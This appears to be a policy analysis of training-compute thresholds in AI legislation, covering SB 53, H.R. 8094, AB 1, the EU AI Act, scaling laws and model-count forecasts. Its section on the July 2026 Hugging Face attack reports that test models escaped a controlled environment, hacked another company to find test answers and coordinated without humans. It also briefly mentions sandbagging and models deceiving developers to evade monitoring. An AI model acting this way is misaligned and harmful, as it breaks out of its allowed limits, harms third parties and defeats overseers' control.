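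Scharre expected the fivefold gap to close soon. He assumed that the compute used for large models was doubling about every ten months, which would close the gap in 23 months. Heim and Koessler's estimate of fourfold growth each year gives 14 months. According to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations by July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4's release. The threshold in Biden's 2023 order therefore corresponded to roughly the next generation of models, and it was deliberately set to cover no developer when he signed the order.

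The order also required companies to report any computing cluster able to perform 10^20 operations per second. Fist calculated that such a cluster, running at 30% of its peak, could complete a 10^26-operation training run in about 40 days. Officials may have derived one figure from the other, but neither Fist nor the order says that they did.

The order does not explain why it uses 10^26 rather than 5 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^26, either of which would also have exceeded GPT-4's training compute. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, a 2024 news report, says drafters of such rules acknowledged that the figure was an imperfect starting point for separating the best current systems from the next generation. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reports that the export bureau considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance.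 This is a reason to measure compute, but it would support 10^25 or 10^27 equally well. *Beyond FLOPs*, a 2026 article by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at Cravath, concludes that the United States and the EU adopted different thresholds without elaborating on the rationale for either.

Another rule from the same administration suggests that it had no settled view of how much compute makes a model dangerous. The Treasury's restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI, in effect from 2 January 2025, prohibit certain deals involving systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 for mainly biological data, and require companies to report some deals from 10^23. The general threshold for prohibition is ten times lower than the one in the Biden administration's executive order, and the biological threshold is ten times higher. The thresholds in both are policy choices about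 how many companies or deals to examine.

The officials' stated aim in choosing 10^26 operations was only to cover whatever came after the models of 2023. KSL found that some lawmakers and safety advocates instead read the figure as the level at which AI might help create weapons of mass destruction or carry out catastrophic cyberattacks. If a legislature copies the figure years later, it will no longer separate the next models from existing ones, which was its original purpose.

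### The case for measuring compute

The case for using training compute as the measure is much stronger than the case for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for the measure. They call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk but still consider it the best available tool for deciding which models deserve a closer look.

Their argument starts with scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers have found in how models improve with size. During training, a language model predicts the next token over and over, and its average error is called the loss. As developers increase training compute C, the loss L tends to fall along a smooth curve, in its simplest form:

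L ≈ a × C^(−b)

Researchers estimate the constants a and b from experiments. If b were 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute would lower the loss by about 11%, and twice as much by about 3%. These reductions are small, but models with lower loss have generally also been better at useful tasks, such as writing code and answering biology questions.

The link between compute and risk has three steps. More compute lowers a model's loss, lower loss makes the model more capable, and greater capability makes it more dangerous. None of these steps is fully reliable. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. The overall link is weaker than the individual steps because their errors compound. If the correlation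 at each step were 0.8, and compute affected risk in no other way, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

Scaling laws also can't justify a particular threshold, because the curve is smooth. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations should be almost as capable as one trained with 1.1 × 10^26 by the same methods. This weakens another of Heim and Koessler's arguments, that a compute test is hard to evade because a developer who uses less compute gets a less capable model. The argument holds for a developer who cuts compute by a factor of ten, but one who stops just below the threshold loses very little capability.

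Heim and Koessler still have a point if the alternative to a compute threshold is a test of abilities, which is easier to evade. A developer can choose easy evaluations, or train a model to do badly on a known test while keeping the ability it is meant to measure. With a fixed training method, a developer has no comparable way to keep all of a model's abilities while using far less compute. Better methods make this possible, and they improve every year, but Heim and Koessler regard that as ordinary technical progress rather than evasion. The distinction may not matter much to a regulator, since the law doesn't cover a dangerous model below the threshold either way.

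The remaining arguments are mostly about administration, because compute is a single number that a developer knows early and can calculate easily. Knowing it early can also help with safety, since thieves could steal a model before its release, and a developer that knows a run will cross the threshold can secure its computers in advance. Heim and Koessler add that cloud providers could confirm the figure without seeing a developer's data or model design, if regulators can get the records.

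Heim and Koessler rated possible measures on these qualities in what they call a first-pass ranking. Four of them bear on the tests in H.R. 8094:

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | Known before training | Outsiders can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Tests of a model's abilities | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
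| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Estimates of risk | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

The ratings are two researchers' judgements, not measurements, and the high score for outside verification looks generous. Even so, they show that training compute leads because of its scores for measurement, timing and verification. It scores lower on risk than ability tests and risk estimates do.

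A compute threshold also simplifies administration because it exempts universities and start-ups without a separate rule. They can rarely afford a run of 10^26 operations, which Heim and Koessler priced at about $70 million in 2024. However, this exemption shrinks as compute gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the price of a given run falls tenfold in about seven years, and the law would cover smaller and smaller organisations without any decision to extend it.

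Opponents have worried more about the companies that remain covered. The investor Ben Horowitz asked on a podcast in 2024 what would happen if a cure for cancer required a model of that size. His objection is strong against a law that blocks or delays large models, but much weaker against one that requires developers to publish information about them, since developers can still train and release the models.

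### A first filter

In general, a cruder test should trigger lighter duties. Compute tracks risk only roughly, so Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold to decide only which developers get a closer look. A developer above the threshold would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and might take a few precautions in the meantime, such as stronger security. The results would determine which lasting safeguards the law requires. If they showed that the model was harmless, the developer could drop the precautions.

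They find the same structure in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. The EU's AI Act comes close to their design, because a developer above the Act's compute threshold can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk.

American disclosure laws follow this plan only in part. Their duties are fairly light, as the argument requires, and SB 53 makes large developers describe how they assess catastrophic risk. But a developer that crosses 10^26 operations can't leave SB 53's scope by proving that its model is harmless. Under H.R. 8094, a provider that meets the compute test owes the full set of disclosures at once, with no second stage.

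Officials also set the threshold somewhat high for a filter. Missing a dangerous model does more damage than catching a harmless one, because nobody examines the missed model, while the harmless one only gets an unnecessary check. This is a reason to set the threshold low. Heim and Koessler distinguish three options: covering only models beyond the current frontier, covering those at the frontier as well, or including models some way behind it. The executive order took the first option, which concentrates on models whose abilities nobody has yet seen. This option covers the fewest models but is the most likely to miss a dangerous one. Heim and Koessler accepted it as one reasonable choice in 2024, on the understanding that regulators would keep revising the figure.

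Heim and Koessler also recommend counting only pre-training, the large initial run, because the scaling laws describe that stage and because later training usually took about 1% as much compute. The American laws count later training as well. That now seems safer because, as Heim and Koessler warn, pre-training might become less important to a model's final abilities. A count limited to pre-training would then increasingly miss what makes a model capable.

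### California's advice on scoping

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom relied on a group of academics to advise on what should replace it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published that group's conclusions in June 2025. They sort possible thresholds into four kinds:

- properties of the developer, such as its number of employees;
- the cost of making the model, including training compute;
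- properties of the model, such as its score on a test of finding software flaws;
- its impact, such as the number of commercial users.

Their main advice is to begin with the law's purpose. Legislators can use revenue or headcount if they want to protect start-ups, test for a dangerous ability if they want to prevent its misuse, and measure how widely people rely on a model if they fear large-scale disruption. They should turn to the practical questions of timing, measurement and outside verification only after that. SB 53 later adopted these questions almost directly for the yearly review of its definitions.

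Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators not to use compute alone, and say that if they use it at all, it may work best as an initial filter. They accept that developers can estimate compute early and by fairly authoritative methods. But models for text, images and other media need very different amounts, improvements in training may force frequent updates to the threshold, and compute does not indicate how people will use a model. They add that developers were using more compute to run models and relatively less to train them.

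They also had reservations about measuring the size of the company. DeepSeek had just shown that a small firm can build an influential model, while a headcount test might cover a huge manufacturer that was only trying AI out. They preferred tests of risk and impact in principle, but thought the methods for both needed more work. SB 53 relied on compute and revenue, which were more practical. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn recount that Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, called the 10^26 threshold "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. The industry group Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill, called it "an arbitrary proxy for capability and risk". The history of the exact figure makes "arbitrary" hard to dispute. Compute itself is a poor proxy, but legislators had good reasons for choosing it.

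### Whether the same reasons suit consumer disclosure

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds for addressing large-scale harm from general-purpose models, but advise against using them for anything else. They argue that copyright and privacy problems can arise with a model of any size, so rules about them should cover all general-purpose models. Unfair decisions in hiring or education depend on how an organisation uses a model, so the rules should cover that use. By their reasoning, 10^26 operations is the wrong condition for requiring H.R. 8094's disclosures about training data and users' data.

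More compute could either increase or reduce the harm from unreliable answers. A more capable model usually makes fewer mistakes, but more people use it and they trust it with more important questions. Suppose a small model gives bad medical advice to 5% of its one million users, and a large one to 1% of its 20 million. The large model misleads 200,000 people and the small one 50,000. The large model does more harm in this example because it has more users, and compute adds to the harm only by making the model good enough to attract them. Heim and Koessler say that nobody yet has the data to tell which effect is stronger overall.

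Compute still has one use in a consumer law before release, when a model has no users to count. A company that spends many millions of dollars on training probably hopes to reach a large market, so compute can help predict how popular the model will be. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with user numbers so that a law covers the most widely used models. A compute threshold also keeps its administrative advantages, since a company can plan its disclosures during training and small developers are mostly exempt.

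However, there is no particular justification for using 10^26 operations to predict a model's popularity. Officials chose that number with national security in mind, to separate GPT-4 from its successors. GPT-4 would have fallen below the threshold on the leaked estimate of its training compute, although millions of people were using it through ChatGPT by the end of 2023. A drafter who wanted a compute test for consumer purposes would have to base the threshold on the compute used to train models that later reached a mass audience.

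## Checking the 10^26 line against the models and incidents of 2026

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders overestimate how much compute it takes to train Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Some took far fewer. Some of the most capable models of the year are therefore not "frontier models" under the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

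### What Anthropic's statement establishes

McCandlish did not name the models or give a total for any of them. The word "most" also means that the largest ones could be above the threshold. *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), reports that McCandlish confirmed in a follow-up post that the figure includes reinforcement learning. This rules out the simplest explanation, that Anthropic had counted only pre-training.

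This leaves unclear how Anthropic treated rollouts or synthetic data. In the earlier hypothetical case, counting those two items raised a developer's total from 7.8 × 10^25 to 1.18 × 10^26. Whether a model close to the threshold is "below 10^26" can therefore depend on the counting rule. The models that used "considerably less" are probably below the threshold under any rule.

The statement is better evidence than any outside estimate, because Anthropic has the records. The company also has little reason to understate its compute to avoid regulation. Since June 2026 it has argued for a threshold of 10^25, and McCandlish expects that change to bring more Claude models under the law. He acknowledged that publishing the information puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. On the other hand, saying that it trains more efficiently than its rivals flatters the company, and McCandlish conceded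 that he has no access to their figures, so his disclosure covers only one developer.

If a lower threshold would cover *more* Claude models, the present one presumably covers some already, and a single model above 10^26 operations is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer in California. The threshold still matters for individual models, because several of the law's duties apply to each frontier model. According to the National Law Review's summary, a large frontier developer must publish a report on a new frontier model's capabilities, limitations and safety assessments before deploying it. SB 53 would not require this report for a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, even if it were more capable than an older one trained with 2 × 10^26. The public would have to rely on Anthropic to publish one voluntarily.

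H.R. 8094 would avoid this particular gap, because its disclosures cover every foundation model that a covered provider offers.

### How many models are above 10^26

Other public statements about the training compute of the largest models are hard to reconcile. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, put leading models at about 10^27 operations. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has stated that no model reaches 10^26. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in October 2025 that a few do. *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, an MIT FutureTech essay on the history of computing costs, puts Claude Opus at around 10^26, so the model could be on either side of the threshold.

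Part of the disagreement is over whether to count models whose training compute is only estimated. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and Heim and Koessler found in July 2024 that none had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations. Counting only confirmed models gives a number close to zero, and including estimates raises it. Epoch AI, for example, has estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. That model would be above the threshold even if the estimate were three times too high. Carnegie's "a few" fits this evidence better than Brookings's "none".

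The statements also describe different models. Sacks was talking about the leading models, while McCandlish was talking about most of one company's releases, which include smaller and cheaper models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in backslashN's thread, notes that McCandlish's wording is consistent with Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, being above 10^26. He guesses that some earlier Opus models are the ones below.

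The rest of the gap comes from guesswork in outside estimates. For example, Nesov first estimated that the Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and that Anthropic trained them on 120 tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives 6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13), or about 3 × 10^26 operations. After McCandlish's statement, he changed his guess to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13), or about 7.3 × 10^25.

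Both sets of inputs are plausible, but one puts the model at three times the threshold and the other at less than three-quarters of it. Nesov's revision halves the number of chips and assumes 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit, which halves the operations each chip performs. Nobody outside Anthropic could have told from the model's price and behaviour which estimate was right.

Sacks's figure looks too high for the Claude models on sale in 2026. Nesov estimates Fable 5.0 at perhaps 3 × 10^26, and expects about 1.5 × 10^27 only for a larger model whose pre-training Anthropic has postponed until January 2027. But 10^27 could be right for another developer's largest model, since McCandlish believes that his competitors use more compute for the same result. Most likely, several models exceed 10^26 as of December 2026, most by less than a factor of ten. A precise count would need records that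 only the developers have.

Many more models fall below the threshold. Epoch AI found 11 models above 10^23 operations in 2020 and 81 by 2024. Almost half of the 81 had parameters that anyone could download, and most of those took between 10^23 and 10^24 operations. The threshold was meant to exclude models of that size, but it now also excludes some models at the frontier.

### The attack on Hugging Face

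An incident in July 2026 tested the laws in a different way. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models, disclosed an intrusion. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to Fortune (2026). The models had left a controlled test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test OpenAI was giving them.

The test measured hacking ability, so the models were told to hack, but they weren't told to attack another company. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. OpenAI staff later said the models had communicated with one another without human involvement, according to a second article in Fortune (2026).

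Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. None of these events triggered California's disclosure law, and OpenAI made its own incident public voluntarily. By November the state government was referring to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Ziosi expects such incidents to become more frequent and more serious as models improve.

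SB 53 could have missed the attack for two reasons. The models might have been below 10^26 operations, or the attack might not have been the kind of incident that the law requires developers to report. The second reason is easier to establish. A "critical safety incident", in the text that AGORA reproduces, is one of four things:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters without authorisation, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury;
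- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The legal research group LawAI points out that the first three require actual harm. The intrusion into a company's database was serious, but nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below the billion dollars in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. One could argue that the fourth applied, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether its models would deceive it. But someone would also have to show that the models used deception against OpenAI rather than simply breaking out. LawAI says it is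 "far from clear" whether the fourth applied, and the same doubt applies in New York and Illinois, which define these incidents identically.

California officials decided that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told the news site Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

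McCandlish gives the other explanation, which is that, according to IT之家, relying on the 10^26 threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. This could also be true, because every SB 53 category concerning a model's own conduct or its parameters refers to a *frontier* model. If the models that attacked Hugging Face took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, SB 53 would not have required a report under those categories even if somebody had been injured. But McCandlish works for a competitor and says he doesn't know other developers' training compute, so settling the question would require the figure that OpenAI holds.

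The definition of an incident was therefore probably enough to exclude the attack, and the compute threshold may have been a second obstacle. Whether it was affects how the law would need to be amended. If the models took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, they were already above the threshold, so lowering it to 10^25 would have changed nothing and only a broader definition of an incident would have produced a report. If they took 8 × 10^25, the broader definition would also have had to apply to models below 10^26.

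Timing may complicate this further, because a model that has used 6 × 10^25 of a planned 3 × 10^26 training operations is not yet a frontier model, although its developer is already a frontier developer. OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. Constantin's account of the request mentions no change to the compute threshold, which Anthropic wants lowered. The two proposals address different gaps, and a law could need both.

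The state's review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. As summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends expanding incident reporting, which addresses the definition. It also calls for independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, that phrase would remove the scope rule altogether. AB 1, the bill that followed in December, keeps a compute threshold but lowers it to 10^25, as Mowshowitz notes.

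*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general began investigating OpenAI after the attack and sued in November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's security practices. A lawsuit can force a company to produce evidence, but it comes months after the event, whereas a reporting duty would have required OpenAI to tell the state within 15 days.

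Some of this was a political choice. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53's supporters narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They removed foundation models below the compute threshold, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The legislature knew that the final law would miss capable models below 10^26, but it could not have known how soon developers would build them.

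### Why ability and training compute have come apart

The case for a compute threshold relies on comparisons between models trained in the same way. But developers constantly change their methods, and five kinds of change let a model do more than one would expect from its training compute.

The most general is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Better network designs, training data and training settings all improve it. McCandlish attributes a large part of recent progress to such improvements, and he expects them to come faster as AI systems take over more of the research. Nesov guesses that the new methods available in 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of about three, so a model that previously needed 3 × 10^26 operations would now need about 10^26.

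Distillation lets a developer benefit from a large training run it did not pay for, usually without counting that run's operations in the new model's total. Companies with few chips have the most incentive to distill. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

Epoch AI still regards such a shortage of compute as a huge handicap, so distillation doesn't make compute irrelevant. Distillation also does limited damage to a disclosure law if the stronger model is above the threshold, because that model's developer has already had to report what it can do, and the distilled model can usually do much the same or somewhat less. But the report won't cover the distilled model's safeguards, which may be weaker or absent.

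Reinforcement learning has changed how much ability developers get from each computing operation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Every earlier GPT model had probably taken more compute than the one before. For GPT-5, OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, and applied them to a smaller model. If a law's threshold had fallen between the two models, it would have required a report on GPT-4.5 but not on GPT-5.

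Epoch AI saw this as a temporary reversal that GPT-6 would probably not repeat. That seems generally right, because a developer with a more efficient method can train an equally good model for less money or spend the same money on a better one, and large developers tend to do both.

Reinforcement learning also weakens the theory behind the threshold, which uses loss to link compute to ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pre-training loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was assessing loss as a basis for limits on AI development, and he still considers it an excellent research tool.

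A model's abilities also depend on how much computation its user gives it. It can reason for longer, try a problem many times and keep the best attempt, or work with copies of itself. None of this counts as training compute. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model with 200 billion active parameters, and each generates 10 million tokens. Together they use 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^10, or 4 × 10^21 operations, which is 1/25,000 of the American threshold. A group of that size might complete work that a single copy couldn't. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models carried out tens of thousands of automated actions and coordinated among themselves, and no one could infer that from a count of their training operations.

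Specialised models are the oldest exception, and the 2023 executive order already allowed for them by setting a lower threshold for models trained on biological data. A company can easily build one from the downloadable models that Epoch AI counted. If it starts with a model that required 10^24 operations and uses another 10^22 to train it for a single field, the total is 1.01 × 10^24, about a hundredth of the threshold. Most such models are harmless, but a threshold based only on compute would not separate them from the few that are dangerous.

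### How quickly a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Algorithmic efficiency is the only one of these changes for which researchers have measured a long-run rate. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every *h* months, it falls to a tenth after:

t = h × log₂(10) ≈ 3.32 × h

Researchers at Epoch AI and their colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, found a halving time of 16 months for image recognition between 2012 and 2019. Nesov's factor of three, which is a guess from outside the company, implies a halving time of 7.6 months if it represents a year's progress, close to the 2024 estimate.

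The table applies these rates to the threshold. The last two columns show how much compute would be enough in early December 2026 to match a model trained with 10^26 operations using the methods of an earlier date.

| Halving time | Months until 10^26 becomes 10^25 | Equivalent of 10^26 in October 2023, when Biden signed the order | Equivalent of 10^26 in September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53 |
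|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 17 | 6 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 27 | 4 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 14 months | 47 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 16 months | 53 | 2 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^25 |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, the central estimate, a developer in December 2026 could match the model that the executive order's drafters had in mind with about a 25th of the compute. A model trained today with just under 10^26 operations, still the threshold in the statute, would be roughly as capable as one trained with 2.5 × 10^27 operations in October 2023.

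These figures are rough. The 2024 estimate measures how well models predict text, so it leaves out much of what reinforcement learning adds, and progress in useful abilities may have been faster. Progress in particular dangerous abilities could have been slower, but nobody has measured it for long enough to know. Some improvements work only on large models, so a developer can't necessarily apply the whole gain to a small one. The range from 5 to 14 months makes a thirtyfold difference over three years. A drafter can rely on the direction of the trend but should be wary of any schedule that depends on its exact rate.

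The law need not cover fewer developers when the compute needed for a given capability falls, because developers may also train with more compute. If every developer had increased its compute at the fourfold yearly rate that Heim and Koessler estimated, more and more models would have crossed 10^26 even as better methods made each operation more productive. The threshold would then have become too low for its original purpose. McCandlish's statement suggests that most of Anthropic's releases instead became more capable while staying below the threshold.

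### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known academic case against compute thresholds in 2024. She largely rejected both the count of operations as a meaningful measure of a model's risk and a fixed number as a good way to act on that risk. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that people are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. She gave examples of small models that outperformed much larger ones released a year or two earlier, and pointed to techniques that improve a model after its main training run using little additional compute.

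She also observed that few models in use at the time met the American or European criteria. The thresholds were therefore a precaution against future models, and they would work only if the dangerous ones turned out to be those above the chosen number.

Heim and Koessler argue for using a compute threshold as a first filter, which doesn't have to measure risk exactly. Many of Hooker's examples are weaker objections to a threshold used this way. A model with 3 × 10^26 operations may be less dangerous than one with 2 × 10^26, but that doesn't matter if both get examined.

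But the reply depends on the filter missing few of the models that need examining, and the evidence of 2026 favours Hooker on this point. Suppose a developer releases ten models in a year, three of them above 10^26. Four of the ten advance the frontier, and two of those four are below the threshold. A law that looks only at models above 10^26 would miss half of the models that matter. The numbers are invented, but McCandlish's statement describes a similar situation, and the errors he reports are all models that the threshold would miss, which is the most serious kind of error for a filter.

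The compute threshold has been better at identifying companies than individual models. Anthropic appears to be a frontier developer under SB 53 even though it has efficient models, because it has presumably trained larger ones too. A company at the frontier usually wants to know what its methods can do at the largest scale it can manage, and a single training run above the threshold is enough to meet the law's compute test. Hooker's examples of small models beating large ones are less of a problem for a law that uses compute to identify the developer and then requires information about all of its capable models. SB 53 uses compute to identify the developer but doesn't require information about all of its capable models.

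Nesov also makes a point in the threshold's favour. If a model as capable as Fable 5.0 used to take 3 × 10^26 operations and better methods have cut that by a factor of three, reproducing it still takes about 10^26, and matching the later Fable 5.2 takes more. On his guesses, the strongest class of public models has not yet fallen below the threshold, but it has no margin left. Another halving, which takes eight months at the central rate, would put a model like Fable 5.0 at 5 × 10^25.

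A new company could then build such a model without ever training anything larger. It would have no duties under SB 53 or New York's law, and H.R. 8094 would cover it only through one of the bill's other three tests. Even the 7.3 × 10^25 operations in Nesov's revised guess for Opus 4 would cost only about $100 million in chip rental, at $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its peak. No such company is yet known to exist, mainly because Anthropic's methods are secret and few people could reproduce them today.

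## Setting another number and keeping it up to date

The 10^26 threshold missed some of the best models of 2026, and legislators now have to decide whether to keep it, lower it to 10^25, tie it to the largest model of the day or stop using compute. Better methods let a smaller training run produce the same abilities, so the threshold should fall over time if the law is aimed at a certain level of danger. Developers also have more computing power every year, so more models cross any fixed threshold, and a law aimed at a few leading companies should have one that rises.

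### The dispute over 10^25

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework that would require frontier developers to test their models for certain catastrophic risks, show how they have reduced those risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency with power to act on the results. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*, the framework would cover models above 10^25 operations whose developers have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

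Anthropic also turned the framework into draft legislation and shared it with a few congressional offices. This became public in October through reports such as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

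David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, objected on 17 October that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though he thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that smaller firms and independent developers would find the costs harder to absorb than well-funded laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his view that 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundredth of what leading models use.

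Sacks is right about the compute test on its own. A run of 10^25 operations needs about 7 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% of their peak, which costs $14 million at $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up can afford that now, and the price keeps falling.

The framework also has a company-size test, which answers most of this objection. A start-up with a $14 million training run and $30 million in AI revenue would have to increase that revenue almost seventeenfold, or spend over $1 billion on research, before the rules applied. Over time, however, more ordinary software companies will pass $500 million in AI revenue as they add AI features, and some will train a model above 10^25 that is far from the frontier. The rules would then cover companies they weren't meant for, though these would be large companies, not start-ups.

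California's AB 1 uses the same compute threshold but protects small developers less. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that the bill would extend the state's rules to more companies. According to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, some requirements apply to every frontier developer of any size. The start-up with the $14 million run would therefore have some duties under AB 1, though it has none under SB 53 or Anthropic's framework.

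AB 1's heavier duties also begin much lower, at $100 million a year in frontier AI research and development. For example, a laboratory might have no revenue, spend $300 million a year on such research and have trained one model with 3 × 10^25 operations. AB 1 would treat it as a large frontier developer, but SB 53 does not cover it and Anthropic's framework would not either. Sacks's objection is therefore stronger against AB 1 than against the proposal he was criticising. Whether the burden is excessive depends on what the final bill requires of small developers. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, expects the legislature to fix some technical problems before it is final.

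### The European presumption

The EU has used 10^25 since 2024, but only as a presumption. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training compute exceeds 10^25. The legal standard therefore changes as the most advanced models improve, even though the compute number is fixed.

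Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. With the notice, it can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk. A provider might argue, for instance, that its model took 2 × 10^25 operations only because of an inefficient design, and show that the model does much worse than the leading models on tests of hacking and biology. The word "exceptionally" suggests that the Commission should rarely accept such arguments.

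Developers can use rebuttal to exclude some models that the threshold shouldn't have caught, and the Commission can designate some smaller models that it missed. This makes the exact number less important than in California, where developers above the threshold can't contest their coverage and officials can't add developers below it. It also means more work for officials and less certainty for companies, since a developer whose model was trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, can't be sure that the Commission won't designate it.

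The best available count of models above 10^25 is in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which cites Epoch AI's estimate of about 30 publicly available models in April 2025. Two of these were above 10^26. The EU's rules could cover fewer models, because the Act doesn't apply to a model offered only in China, for example, and it was unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose. The rules could also cover more, because companies that modify a model can become providers themselves.

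### How many models will cross a fixed threshold

Kumar and Manning also forecast the number of models above each threshold at the end of every year to 2028. Their method has four steps.

1. They project the total compute available for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
2. They assign 40% of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
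3. They assume that the largest training run takes between about 5% and 50% of the year's training compute, and that models within a factor of ten of it share about 90%. Models in the next factor of ten down share about 9%. These proportions follow the pattern of 2017–2023.
4. They draw models of suitable sizes at random until the compute in each size range runs out, and repeat the whole simulation 1,000 times.

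The table gives the median forecast, followed in brackets by the range that contains 90% of the simulations. The first three rows are running totals, while the last counts only models released in that year.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Over 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
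| Over 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
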